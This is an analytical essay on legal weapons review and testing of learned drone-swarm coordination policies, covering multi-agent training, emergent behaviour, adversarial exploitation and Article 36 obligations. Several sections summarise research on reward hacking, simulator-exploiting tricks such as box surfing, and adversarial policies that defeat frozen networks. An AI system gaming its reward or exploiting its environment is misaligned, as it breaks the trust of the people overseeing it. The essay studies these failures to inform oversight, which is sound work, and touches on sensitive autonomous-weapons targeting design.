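# Legal Weapons Review and Testing of Learned Drone-Swarm Coordination Policies

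## Learned swarm policies and the reviews they face

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate their actions to reach a shared goal. The 1,218 drones that Intel flew in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm in this sense, because an external computer commanded every aircraft. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites the show as an example of behaviour that looks collective without being collaborative. Armed forces want drones that collaborate because they can search a wide area quickly or reach a missile site in greater numbers than the defenders can handle.

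Each drone in a swarm carries software, called its coordination policy, that determines its next action based on what it senses and what it receives from the other drones. Engineers can write this policy by hand as a set of rules. They can also train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, until it produces useful group behaviour in simulation. A policy trained this way is called a learned coordination policy.

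Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires every state that has joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon can lawfully be used before fielding it. The United States has not joined, but it runs its own law-of-war review. For certain autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires approval from senior Pentagon officials. All of these reviewers need to know what the weapon will do, which is hard to determine for a learned swarm because nobody wrote down the group's behaviour.

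### Coordination by hand-written rules

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish the order a human gives to a swarm from how the swarm carries it out. An operator might choose a target and authorise the swarm to attack it. The drones then determine which of them will strike, based on parameters such as distance and payload. Each drone runs its own copy of the same algorithm, so no central computer is needed. In some designs, one drone leads and the rest follow, while other designs use voting or auctions.

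An auction is an example of a coordination rule that is easy to understand. One drone detects a vehicle and broadcasts its position. Every drone then computes a bid from its distance to the vehicle, its battery level and its remaining munitions. The drone with the best bid attacks, and the rest keep searching. An engineer can later replay the bids to explain why drone 7 attacked and drone 12 did not.

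Hand-written rules still produce surprises. If a hill blocks the radio link between two halves of the swarm, each half holds its own auction, and two drones can dive on the same vehicle. This double attack is an emergent behaviour, a pattern in the group's conduct that no one wrote into any single drone's program. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules of individual robots relate to the behaviour of the group. Learned policies did not create this problem, but they remove the readable rule from which an engineer would start to investigate it.

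### The example swarm

A hypothetical weapon with round numbers makes the rest easier to follow. It describes no existing product.

- Twenty armed drones each carry an identical copy of one trained network.
- They operate inside a box of 4 km by 4 km.
- The mission lasts thirty minutes.
- There is one target class, armoured vehicles.
- The drones divide search and attack among themselves. A commander orders the launch, and after that no operator chooses the vehicle or the drone that strikes it.

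The box covers 16 square kilometres, or 0.8 per drone if the drones share it evenly, though nothing in the design requires them to. If the network outputs an action ten times a second, each drone takes 18,000 actions in a mission and the swarm takes 360,000. The commander approves the mission but does not approve the individual actions.

A component outside the network can hold the swarm to its box, its half hour and its target class. For example, a geofence can block weapon release beyond the edge of the box. Such restrictions are enforced limits. If only training keeps the drones inside the box, staying inside is a learned tendency of the network and can fail like any other.

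### How training produces a policy

The usual method is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several machines act in the same environment at once and are trained by trial and reward.

Developers begin with a simulator, which for the example swarm would have to model terrain, armoured vehicles, civilian traffic, radio links and drone flight. They also write a reward, a formula that scores what happens. It might give 100 points for a strike on an armoured vehicle, and subtract 500 for a strike on anything else and a little for every second a vehicle goes unfound.

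Training starts with random weights, so the twenty simulated drones wander aimlessly at first. The training algorithm records what each drone sensed, the action the network produced and the reward that followed. It then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to a better score than expected become more likely in similar situations. This process repeats over a very large number of simulated missions, with the terrain and vehicles changing from one to the next.

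In symbols, the policy is π(a | o; θ): the probability of action a, given the observation o (everything the drone has sensed and received) and the weights θ. Training looks for the weights that maximise

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the team's rewards at successive moments, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over simulated missions.

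The formula averages scores over missions that the developers chose to simulate, and a policy can have a high average and still cause a rare disaster. The formula also does not specify how the drones should share the work. If they spread out to search and then converge to attack, they do so because that behavior scored well.

The reward can set a threshold for firing that nobody wrote as a rule. With the numbers above, and ignoring the option of taking another look, an attack has a positive expected score whenever 100p − 500(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the probability that the object is an armoured vehicle. This is true when p is above about 83 per cent. A developer who picked 500 as a suitably large penalty has, perhaps without noticing, pushed the network towards firing at anything more than 83 per cent likely to be an armoured vehicle. The trained network will only approximate that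 threshold, and it may depart from it badly in situations that were rare in the simulation.

The twenty drones share one set of weights, which training adjusts using the experience of all twenty. They behave differently in flight because each receives different observations. During training, developers often add a second network that takes the whole simulated battlefield as input and estimates how good the team's position is. This helps determine which drone's action earned a shared reward. The second network is not used in flight, when each drone has only its own sensors and whatever messages get through.

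Developers would normally freeze the weights before fielding. A frozen network gives identical outputs for identical inputs if the designers have it always take the most probable action. It differs from the auction in where its rules come from. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that data, rather than rules specified by developers, define how a machine learning system functions. It contrasts this with existing air defence systems, whose software fires if an incoming object moves within a set range of speeds and along a set trajectory. An engineer who examined every weight in the example swarm's network would not find a written rule such as "the nearest drone attacks".

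It is unclear how far armed forces already use learned coordination. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes current practice that is well short of the example swarm. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but they later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. In Ukraine, automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine, but hitting one target with a single first-person-view drone still takes three to six people. Bondar and Mande do not discuss trained networks that coordinate a group, so their account doesn't show whether any fielded swarm uses one.

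### Predictability, reliability and opacity

Debates about such weapons often conflate reliability with other qualities. Reliability is how consistently a weapon functions as intended. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* considers scoring it from 0 to 1 but rejects the idea, starting from the simplest case, how often a rifle jams. A rifle that jams once in ten thousand rounds on a clean range may jam far more often in sand or frost, so the figure means little without the conditions, and a swarm's reliability depends on many more conditions than a rifle's.

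Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, and with what effects, in given conditions. The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the weapon carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it in a particular circumstance. An anti-personnel mine is highly reliable and very predictable in the narrow sense, because it goes off whenever something heavy enough presses on it. But whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. Similarly, the user of a loitering munition that attacks only one type of radar signal may not know which radar it will find or whether civilians live near it.

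The machine's behaviour and its effects in a given place are therefore separate questions. Suppose tests showed conclusively that the example swarm attacks only armoured vehicles. That would tell a commander most of what they want to know about using it over an empty training area, but the same behaviour could kill many people in a town where armoured vehicles stand between apartment blocks. Any weapon that its surroundings can trigger has uncertain effects, and a learned policy adds uncertainty about how the machine itself will behave.

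Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study published in September 2020, examines predictability and understandability in military AI. According to UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), the study was needed because diplomats had been discussing the "black box dilemma" of military AI without agreeing what it means for a system to be predictable or understandable, or how anyone would measure and enforce a threshold. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the study's conclusion that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the person who has to understand the system and on the environment in which it operates.

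Whether a swarm is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting it. A developer who has watched a million simulated missions may foresee how the drones will split up around a ridge, while the officer who launches them after a two-day course may not. Spazian and colleagues add that if the rules require users to understand and anticipate such a system, those users may bear more responsibility for its effects than they would with a conventional weapon.

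Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp how a system works and why it acts as it does. Explainability is narrower and more technical. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describes it as a clear account of how a system arrives at its outputs that does not try to capture every calculation. One common technique is to fit a simple surrogate model to the outputs of a complex model. For the example swarm, an analyst could record a million actions and fit a short decision tree to them. The resulting tree might be "attack if no other drone is closer" and match 95 per cent of the recorded actions. That would be useful, but the other 5 per cent could well include the cases a reviewer cares about most. Marijan stresses that such methods only approximate the model, and cites scholars who say they provide an "ersatz understanding".

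A policy is opaque when there is no explanation of its actions that people can use. "Opaque" can also refer to secrecy or technical illiteracy. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box*, published at West Point, expects military AI to suffer from both, but finds the greatest challenge in a mismatch between how the system processes information and how people do. That ranking seems right for a weapons reviewer, who can deal with secrecy by getting a security clearance and with illiteracy by taking a course in machine learning, but will still be unable to translate the network's weights into reasons.

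Opacity is also a different property from autonomy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats the two separately and sees the problem in combining them, because a weapon that selects and engages targets using an opaque recognition system may cause mistaken engagements that no one could have foreseen.

An opaque policy can still be predictable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and they knew well enough that it relieved headaches. Enough trials can support a forecast without an explanation, provided the conditions of use resemble those of the trials. The lack of an explanation matters most when something goes wrong. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that it hinders the diagnosis of failures, and engineers who cannot explain why a drone struck a bus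 will struggle to predict whether another drone will do the same.

### The American processes

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes several US procedures called "reviews". One is the law-of-war weapons review, the American counterpart of an Article 36 review, in which lawyers determine whether a weapon could be used lawfully. The Pentagon has conducted these reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and Directive 5000.01 now requires them. For the example swarm, the lawyers would ask, among other things, whether its attacks can be directed at armoured vehicles and kept off everything else.

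The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is a policy review in which senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon meets the department's own requirements, once before formal development and again before fielding. Those requirements can go beyond the law, so a swarm that the lawyers consider lawful may still fail to get approval. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

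Test and evaluation consists of the trials and analysis that establish what a system does and how often it fails, but it grants no permission. It is closely tied to verification, which checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the intended use. The example swarm could pass verification by following a specification to "attack armoured vehicles" but fail validation because its users also needed it to spare vehicles whose crews are surrendering.

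The three processes have different purposes and end in different documents, but Wood and Hamilton point out that all three draw on the same evidence. This saves work, but it also means that three favourable results are not three independent checks. Suppose the developers of the example swarm left farm machinery out of their simulator, and the testers took their scenarios from the same simulator. The test report would then show no attacks on combine harvesters, and both the lawyers and the senior officials would base their reviews on that report.

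## Why a learned swarm's behaviour is hard to foresee

Leaving combine harvesters out of a simulator is an ordinary mistake that a careful team could fix. But even if the simulator contained every object in the 4 km box, the swarm could still behave unexpectedly. The simplest reason is the number of situations that twenty drones can get into together.

### Counting the joint situations

Suppose each drone is always in one of five modes: searching, tracking a vehicle, attacking, relaying messages or returning. A trained network need not have distinct modes, so this simplification makes the reviewer's job easier than it really is. One drone has 5 possibilities, two drones have 5 × 5 = 25, and twenty have

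5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625

or about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint assignments. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need about three years.

The drones are identical, so a reviewer might object that it makes no difference whether drone 7 or drone 12 is the one attacking. If only the number of drones in each mode matters, the question is how many ways there are to split twenty drones among five modes. Picture twenty dots in a row with four dividers placed among them. Each arrangement of these 24 symbols gives one split, so the count is

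C(24, 4) = 10,626

which the same computer would finish in about a hundredth of a second.

Most of that saving disappears once position matters. "Three drones attacking" could mean three drones diving on one vehicle, or on three vehicles in different corners of the box. Dividing the box into sixteen 1 km squares gives each drone 16 × 5 = 80 combinations of square and mode. Even if the drones are still interchangeable, there are C(99, 20) ways to distribute them, or about 4.3 × 10²⁰. The computer would now need about 14 million years, and a 1 km square is still far too coarse to show whether a drone is above a tank or the bus next to it.

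Timing makes the swarm's behaviour harder to foresee, because a drone that attacks before its neighbour has finished looking may cause a different outcome from one that waits. If a tester recorded only the number of drones in each mode, once a minute for thirty minutes, there would be 10,626³⁰ possible records, more than 10¹²⁰. Most of these could never occur (a drone cannot get its munition back after using it, for example), but nobody has a list of the ones that could.

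A swarm can face too many situations for testers to check them all, so they have to sample, and then assume that the policy will do similar things in similar situations. But a large number of possible situations doesn't by itself make a system unpredictable. A short rule such as "never fire beyond the fence" covers infinitely many positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of possible states in the board game Go as about 10¹⁷², and trained networks play it better than any human.

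### Why a fixed network can still be unpredictable

The example swarm can behave differently from one mission to the next even if its frozen network is fully deterministic, because no two missions give it identical inputs. The wind may differ, or a message may arrive a tenth of a second late.

How much this matters depends on whether small differences shrink or grow. The standard measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two runs start a tiny distance d₀ apart, then after t steps the distance between them is roughly

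d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

The runs converge if λ is negative, but if it is positive they separate exponentially until they are about as different as the system allows. Mathematicians call this bounded divergence chaotic. For illustration, if λ is 0.1 per step and one drone's starting position differs by 1 cm between two missions, the difference grows to 100 metres after 92 steps, or about nine seconds at ten actions a second. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely would delay this by only 2.3 seconds.

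Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent for trained networks that control simulated bodies. They tested three training methods on seven tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged figure run, in a simulator with no randomness. In one example, changing the starting tilt of a walking figure's torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge significantly after fifty steps. All three methods produced chaos in the four harder tasks. In the three easier tasks, two methods gave stable behaviour. The third gave mild chaos, which would not show up in a test report that recorded only scores, because its scores held steady.

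The experiment used single bodies, and a walking figure is always close to falling over, unlike a drone with a good autopilot. It therefore doesn't show that the example swarm would be chaotic, only that a fixed, deterministic network doesn't rule out chaos. Designers also have some influence over this, since the chaos fell significantly when Young and Pugeault added a penalty for diverging runs to the training.

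### Drones that react to each other with partial information

In a swarm, a small disturbance can spread from drone to drone. If a gust pushes one drone to the left, a second may move into the gap, and a third may then respond to the second. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) traces how military designers took the idea of the swarm from complexity science, which studies systems whose many parts affect one another non-linearly, so that a small cause can have a large effect. He argues that a robotic swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their advantages.

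A learned response can change abruptly with position. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, trained simulated predators and prey, then placed a virtual prey at each point of the arena and recorded how sharply the network would turn it. The output jumped along the lines where two predators were equally near. Its rate of change with position was about 40 there and below 5 elsewhere. Prey just either side of such a line turn in opposite directions, which is sensible when fleeing but means that a tiny shift in position can reverse the action. The example swarm would probably have similar lines, such as where a drone is equally close to two vehicles.

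Crowding can also change a group's behaviour suddenly. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents to reach a single goal on square grids between 8 and 32 cells wide, with agents filling between 3 and 50 per cent of the cells. Each condition was trained fifty times with different random seeds. The agents coordinated well on small, sparse grids. As density rose, the share of runs in which every agent arrived dropped sharply towards zero, and near that drop coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed.

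Yamaguchi's explanation is that each agent's surroundings include other agents, whose behaviour changes as they train. Freezing the weights ends that kind of drift. The experiment also lacked the example swarm's second network, which sees the whole battlefield during training, so the example swarm should train more stably than the agents in the experiment did. A policy trained with twenty drones may still not work with the eleven that survive the first ten minutes. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) warns more generally that good performance in training does not guarantee stability when the density of the swarm or the layout of its surroundings changes.

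Each drone also sees only part of what is happening. Suppose drone 7 detects an armoured vehicle and hears nothing from its neighbours. The other drones may not have found the vehicle, or a hill may be blocking a message from one that is already diving on it. The right action differs between the two cases, but the network's input is the same. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of a related problem it calls state aliasing, in which a policy fails to distinguish similar histories of observations that require different responses.

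Li and colleagues ran an unusually large study, with 82,620 experiments on eighteen tasks, six of which involve swarms of quadrotor drones. They disturbed what the agents sensed, how they acted or the physics around them, sometimes for one agent and sometimes for all. Policies that withstood one kind of disturbance often failed under another. How well a policy tolerated small errors in every agent was also a poor guide to how well it tolerated a large error in one. The researchers call these abilities "uncorrelated", which is a little too strong, since their tests show only that the correlations were significantly lower across kinds of disturbance than within them. Even so, showing that a swarm copes well with gusts does not establish that it can cope with a dirty lens on one drone.

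The agents' robustness also kept changing during training after their normal performance had levelled off. Two versions of a policy saved at different points late in training could therefore score the same in good conditions but respond differently to a fault.

### What the reward leaves out

If the programmer of the example reward forgot to exclude wrecks, the swarm could collect its 100 points five times by hitting the same wrecked tank. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the intended task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for providing coverage to users and hovers near them while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

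A correct reward would not remove every surprise, because training can also exploit flaws in the simulator. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, and treat exploiting simulator flaws separately from reward hacking. They chose the accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs, but it does show that experts in many areas of machine learning have encountered it.

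The best-known example with a group of agents is a hide-and-seek game run by the AI company OpenAI and described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders got 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points if they strayed too far from the play area, but no scoring rule involved the boxes or ramps.

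At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls, and within 10 million more the hiders had started moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent hold the box it was standing on and move along with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

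All of these discoveries took place during training. A swarm with frozen weights would not invent a trick like box surfing during a mission, but it could already have learned one that nobody saw because no test included the right arrangement of objects. Baker and colleagues found that a new skill did not necessarily change a team's reward, so the score might not reveal the trick either.

Much unplanned behaviour is harmless or useful. In the predator-and-prey experiment by Mi and colleagues, prey lost a point when a predator caught them and received a small penalty for moving, but got no reward for staying together. They still herded when predators were around, flocked when there were none, and swirled in circles inside a walled arena. *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tiny simulated swimmers that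 spread out across a channel and impeded the current together, instead of each swimming against it. A reviewer who objected to every unplanned pattern would reject most of what makes learned coordination useful.

### Several equally good conventions

Training can settle on any of several habits that work equally well. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that have to avoid each other. They are safe if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots trained in different runs crash half the time.

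Researchers look for such conventions with cross-play, a test that pairs networks from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used it on agents playing a card game. The self-play score is the average score when partners come from the same run, and the cross-play score is the average when they come from different runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) uses the gap between the two averages to judge whether policies are compatible. If a safe pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0, the swerving robots score 1 in self-play and about 0.5 in cross-play, a gap of about 0.5.

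Agents that train together can develop conventions much odder than swerving left. In the cooking game *OvercookedV2* (2025), they signalled to each other by, for example, putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong recipe.

The drones in the example swarm all carry the same network, so they share its conventions, such as whether to approach a vehicle from the left or the right. Someone who knew the reward and the simulator perfectly still could not predict which side the drones would choose, because training could have produced either convention. They would have to examine the trained network itself. A commander who replaced five lost drones with five carrying a network from another training run might therefore get a swarm that no one had tested.

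Learned policies do not always develop fragile conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which used simulated drivers from five independent training runs, pairs from different runs did about as well as pairs from the same run, possibly because roads leave less room for private signals than a kitchen does. It is unclear whether an open battlefield is more like a road or a kitchen in this respect.

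### Opponents who look for weaknesses

The problems described so far could occur even if the enemy did not respond. A real enemy will change the conditions, such as by jamming radio links or putting out decoys, and may search for inputs that the policy handles badly.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed learned policies in games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The researchers then froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it, in less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner's training had taken. The new blocker fell over, lay on the ground in a contorted position, and won 86 per cent of the time.

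The blocker won because of what the runner observed. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games. Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10 per cent, but the researchers then trained another blocker that won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner.

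Even a system that performs far better than any human can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, a Go program of that strength. Their attacking program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet even amateurs beat the attacking program. It won against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and leave the ring open to capture. Human experts learned to use the same method, which also worked against other Go programs.

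Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but an attacker with some further training beat it 92 per cent of the time, using only a slight variant of the old trick.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that rarely lost to the attackers it had already met. A fresh attacker won 81 per cent of games against it, with under 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, though it won less often when the defender searched further ahead.
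- A different type of neural network turned out to have the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself and so may never explore the positions where it is weak. The example swarm could have the same problem if its simulated enemies behave in equally limited ways. A swarm trained only against vehicles driving along roads may behave very strangely when a crew parks at an odd angle under a tarpaulin.

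In these games the attackers could query the frozen network as often as they liked, whereas in a war an enemy watching from the ground might see only a few attacks. But drones crash, and all twenty carry the same network. An enemy who recovered a working one and managed to extract the network could practise against it for months.

### One network in twenty drones

Identical networks also make errors harder to average out. Suppose all twenty drones in a swarm see the same tractor on each mission, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for an armoured vehicle. If the errors are independent, at least one drone makes the mistake in about 18 per cent of missions, but all twenty will almost certainly never make it together. If the errors are perfectly shared, all twenty make the mistake in 1 per cent of missions and none do in the rest. Both swarms average 0.2 mistaken drones per mission,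 so a reviewer can't distinguish them by their average error rate.

Drones that see a tractor from different angles would make only partly correlated errors in classifying it. But when they run the same network, a second drone's agreement is weak confirmation, and twenty votes for "armoured vehicle" might contain little more information than one.

Giving each drone its own network would not clearly be better. Li and colleagues found that sharing a network often made groups less robust, partly because agents with different jobs need different strategies. But sharing helped when the agents were identical, and the researchers recommend it in that case. In hide-and-seek, agents with separate networks needed more training but went through all the same stages as agents with a shared one, so separate networks would not have prevented the surprises.

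### Regularity in the group as a whole

All of this makes it hard to predict what each drone will do, but the group as a whole can be more predictable. If six vehicles are in the box and the drones coordinate perfectly, exactly six drones attack each time, though which six may vary with the wind.

In the experiment by Mi and colleagues, individual prey reversed their turns abruptly at the lines midway between predators, yet the group reliably gathered along those lines. Its average distance from them settled near 0.05 in the simulator's units. The distance fluctuated while the predators moved and recovered within thirty seconds of their stopping. Three hand-written swarm models settled at about 0.10. After a sudden push, all three went past 0.15, while the learned swarm stayed below it. *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) reports that four-legged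 robots also kept more consistent spacing under a learned policy than under hand-written controllers. A learned swarm can therefore be at least as regular as one that follows written rules. Even the breakdowns in Yamaguchi's grids followed a pattern, since scale and density together showed where coordination would hold or fail.

How far this helps depends on how the drones' actions are related. Suppose each of n drones attacks with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the number of attacks is

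√( n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

If each drone attacks independently with probability p = 0.3, a swarm of twenty makes 6 attacks on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. A swarm of 2,000 makes 600, with a standard deviation of about 20, so its total varies much less relative to the average. If the correlation between any two drones' attacks, ρ, is 0.2, perhaps because a shared network responds to the same misleading sight, the standard deviations rise to about 4.5 and 410, and the larger swarm's total is hardly steadier than the smaller one's, relative to the average. Good coordination pushes ρ below zero, because one drone's attack makes another's less likely, and the total can then vary less than it would if the drones were independent. A swarm that coordinates this well on a normal day could still make strongly correlated errors on a bad one.

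With enough simulated missions, a reviewer might forecast quite accurately how long the example swarm takes to search its box and how many munitions it uses, if real conditions resemble the simulated ones. But the reviewer could not tell from a forecast of six attacks whether one of them would happen as a bus was passing the target.

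## What an Article 36 review asks of a swarm

A lawyer reviewing the example swarm has to reach a decision without being able to foresee every attack. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would, "in some or all circumstances", violate Additional Protocol I or any other international rule that binds the state. The article is one sentence long and doesn't set out a review procedure or mention predictability, so what it requires of a swarm depends heavily on how states and scholars interpret it.

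### Who has to review, and on what basis

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but few seem to carry out this duty. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) put the number of countries known to review new weapons at fewer than 20, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, still uses that figure. Even if all those countries had joined the Protocol, they would make up less than an eighth of its parties.

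The true number may be higher, because Article 36 doesn't oblige a state to publish its reviews. States tend to conduct them in secret and often classify the results. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, but a published procedure doesn't show how thoroughly a state examined a particular weapon. Someone outside the government would usually have no way to find out whether an army had reviewed its learned swarm properly.

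Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons only as a matter of policy and has said expressly that it does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel praises legal reviews but does not call them a customary obligation.

Some lawyers disagree with the American position. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (Cambridge University Press, online 2017) treats Article 36 as the written form of an older customary duty to implement the law in good faith. The ICRC also derives a duty to review from common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. The United States is a party to those conventions, so this duty would bind it. Buchan accepts the argument only in part. In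 his view, common Article 1 requires a state to review a weapon before it reaches the battlefield, but not while the state is still studying or developing it, and the review need only cover the law of war, not all international law. An American swarm would need a legal review either way, so the dispute mostly affects how early the review starts and how much law it covers.

### From study to adoption

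Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. Buchan thinks the review can be fairly light at the study stage but should become more intensive once development begins.

A legal problem in a learned swarm may be easiest to correct if it is found at the study stage, even though there is no trained network to examine yet. A lawyer could read the reward formula, work out the error rate its numbers imply, and find the unwritten 83 per cent threshold for firing. Changing the formula at that point takes almost no work, whereas changing it after training means training again.

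A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval. The United Kingdom does this even when the weapon is already in service with another country's forces. But the seller of a learned swarm may refuse to hand over the simulator, the training data or the weights, which would leave the buyer's lawyers with little more than a test summary and a demonstration.

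A review at adoption can be shorter if the earlier reviews were thorough. The lawyers would still need to confirm that the drones carry the same network the testers examined, since two training runs with the same reward can produce different behavior.

### Circumstances and normal use

The words "in some or all circumstances" mean that a review can end in restrictions as well as approval or a ban. A state can't use a weapon if the law would prohibit its use in all circumstances, but if the law would prohibit its use only in some, the state may field the weapon but must restrict its use. Buchan, for example, thinks a reviewer should permit autonomous incendiary weapons to attack structures and unoccupied vehicles but not people.

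According to the ICRC, a state need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use and doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse, since someone could use almost any weapon illegally. If an officer ignored the manual and launched the example swarm over a refugee camp, that would be misuse and wouldn't show that the review was wrong.

Under this standard, the reviewer does not have to consider reckless commanders but does have to consider emergent behaviour, even if nobody foresaw it. The second point is less obvious. A developer might argue that an attack nobody foresaw was not part of the swarm's expected use, but that confuses the use with its result. If the commander followed every instruction and a drone still hit a bus, it did so in normal use. Jamming, decoys and the loss of half the drones are also normal in a war, so behaviour that emerges under those conditions falls within the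 review too.

### One drone, twenty drones or the software

Before applying any test, the reviewer has to decide what the "weapon" is. No treaty on the law of war defines a swarm, and Hälterlein describes a spectrum from a formation in which a human pilots each robot remotely to a self-organised collective. For the piloted formation, the reviewer could reasonably assess a single drone and treat the formation as ordinary flying. The example swarm is at the self-organised end.

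Reviewing a single drone would miss some of the swarm's most important effects, because they arise only when several drones attack together. Suppose one warhead can disable a vehicle without damaging the house next to it. If four drones dive on the same vehicle, the combined blasts might bring down a wall and kill the people behind it.

States already include some supporting equipment in their reviews. Buchan reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that is a critical component of it. He treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain of steps leads from identifying a target to engaging it. By the same reasoning, the example swarm is one weapon system, consisting of twenty drones, their shared network, the radio links and the components that enforce the limits.

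The coordination software could also need its own review. Suppose a state already owns approved drones that human pilots fly one at a time, and it buys a learned coordination policy to install on them. Lawyers commonly define a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability, and the software would fit that definition. Buchan also argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" when it changes materially. He counts modifying defensive software to attack enemy networks as a material change, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Turning twenty piloted drones into a swarm that chooses its own targets is much more like the software change.

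Finally, Buchan considers attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones a method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing, as opposed to the tactics of a particular unit. This category is less useful in the United States, which according to Buchan reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so American lawyers would have to examine the swarm's behaviour as a property of the weapon system.

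The most sensible approach is to review the complete swarm as a weapon system and its intended use as a method of warfare. The approval should then state the number of drones it covers, because a swarm of a different size, including one reduced by air defence fire, may behave in ways the reviewers never examined.

### Treaties that prohibit particular weapons

A reviewer normally starts by checking whether a treaty specifically prohibits this kind of weapon. *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) points out that Additional Protocol I contains no such bans, so the reviewer must look to other treaties, such as those on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. None of them prohibits drone swarms.

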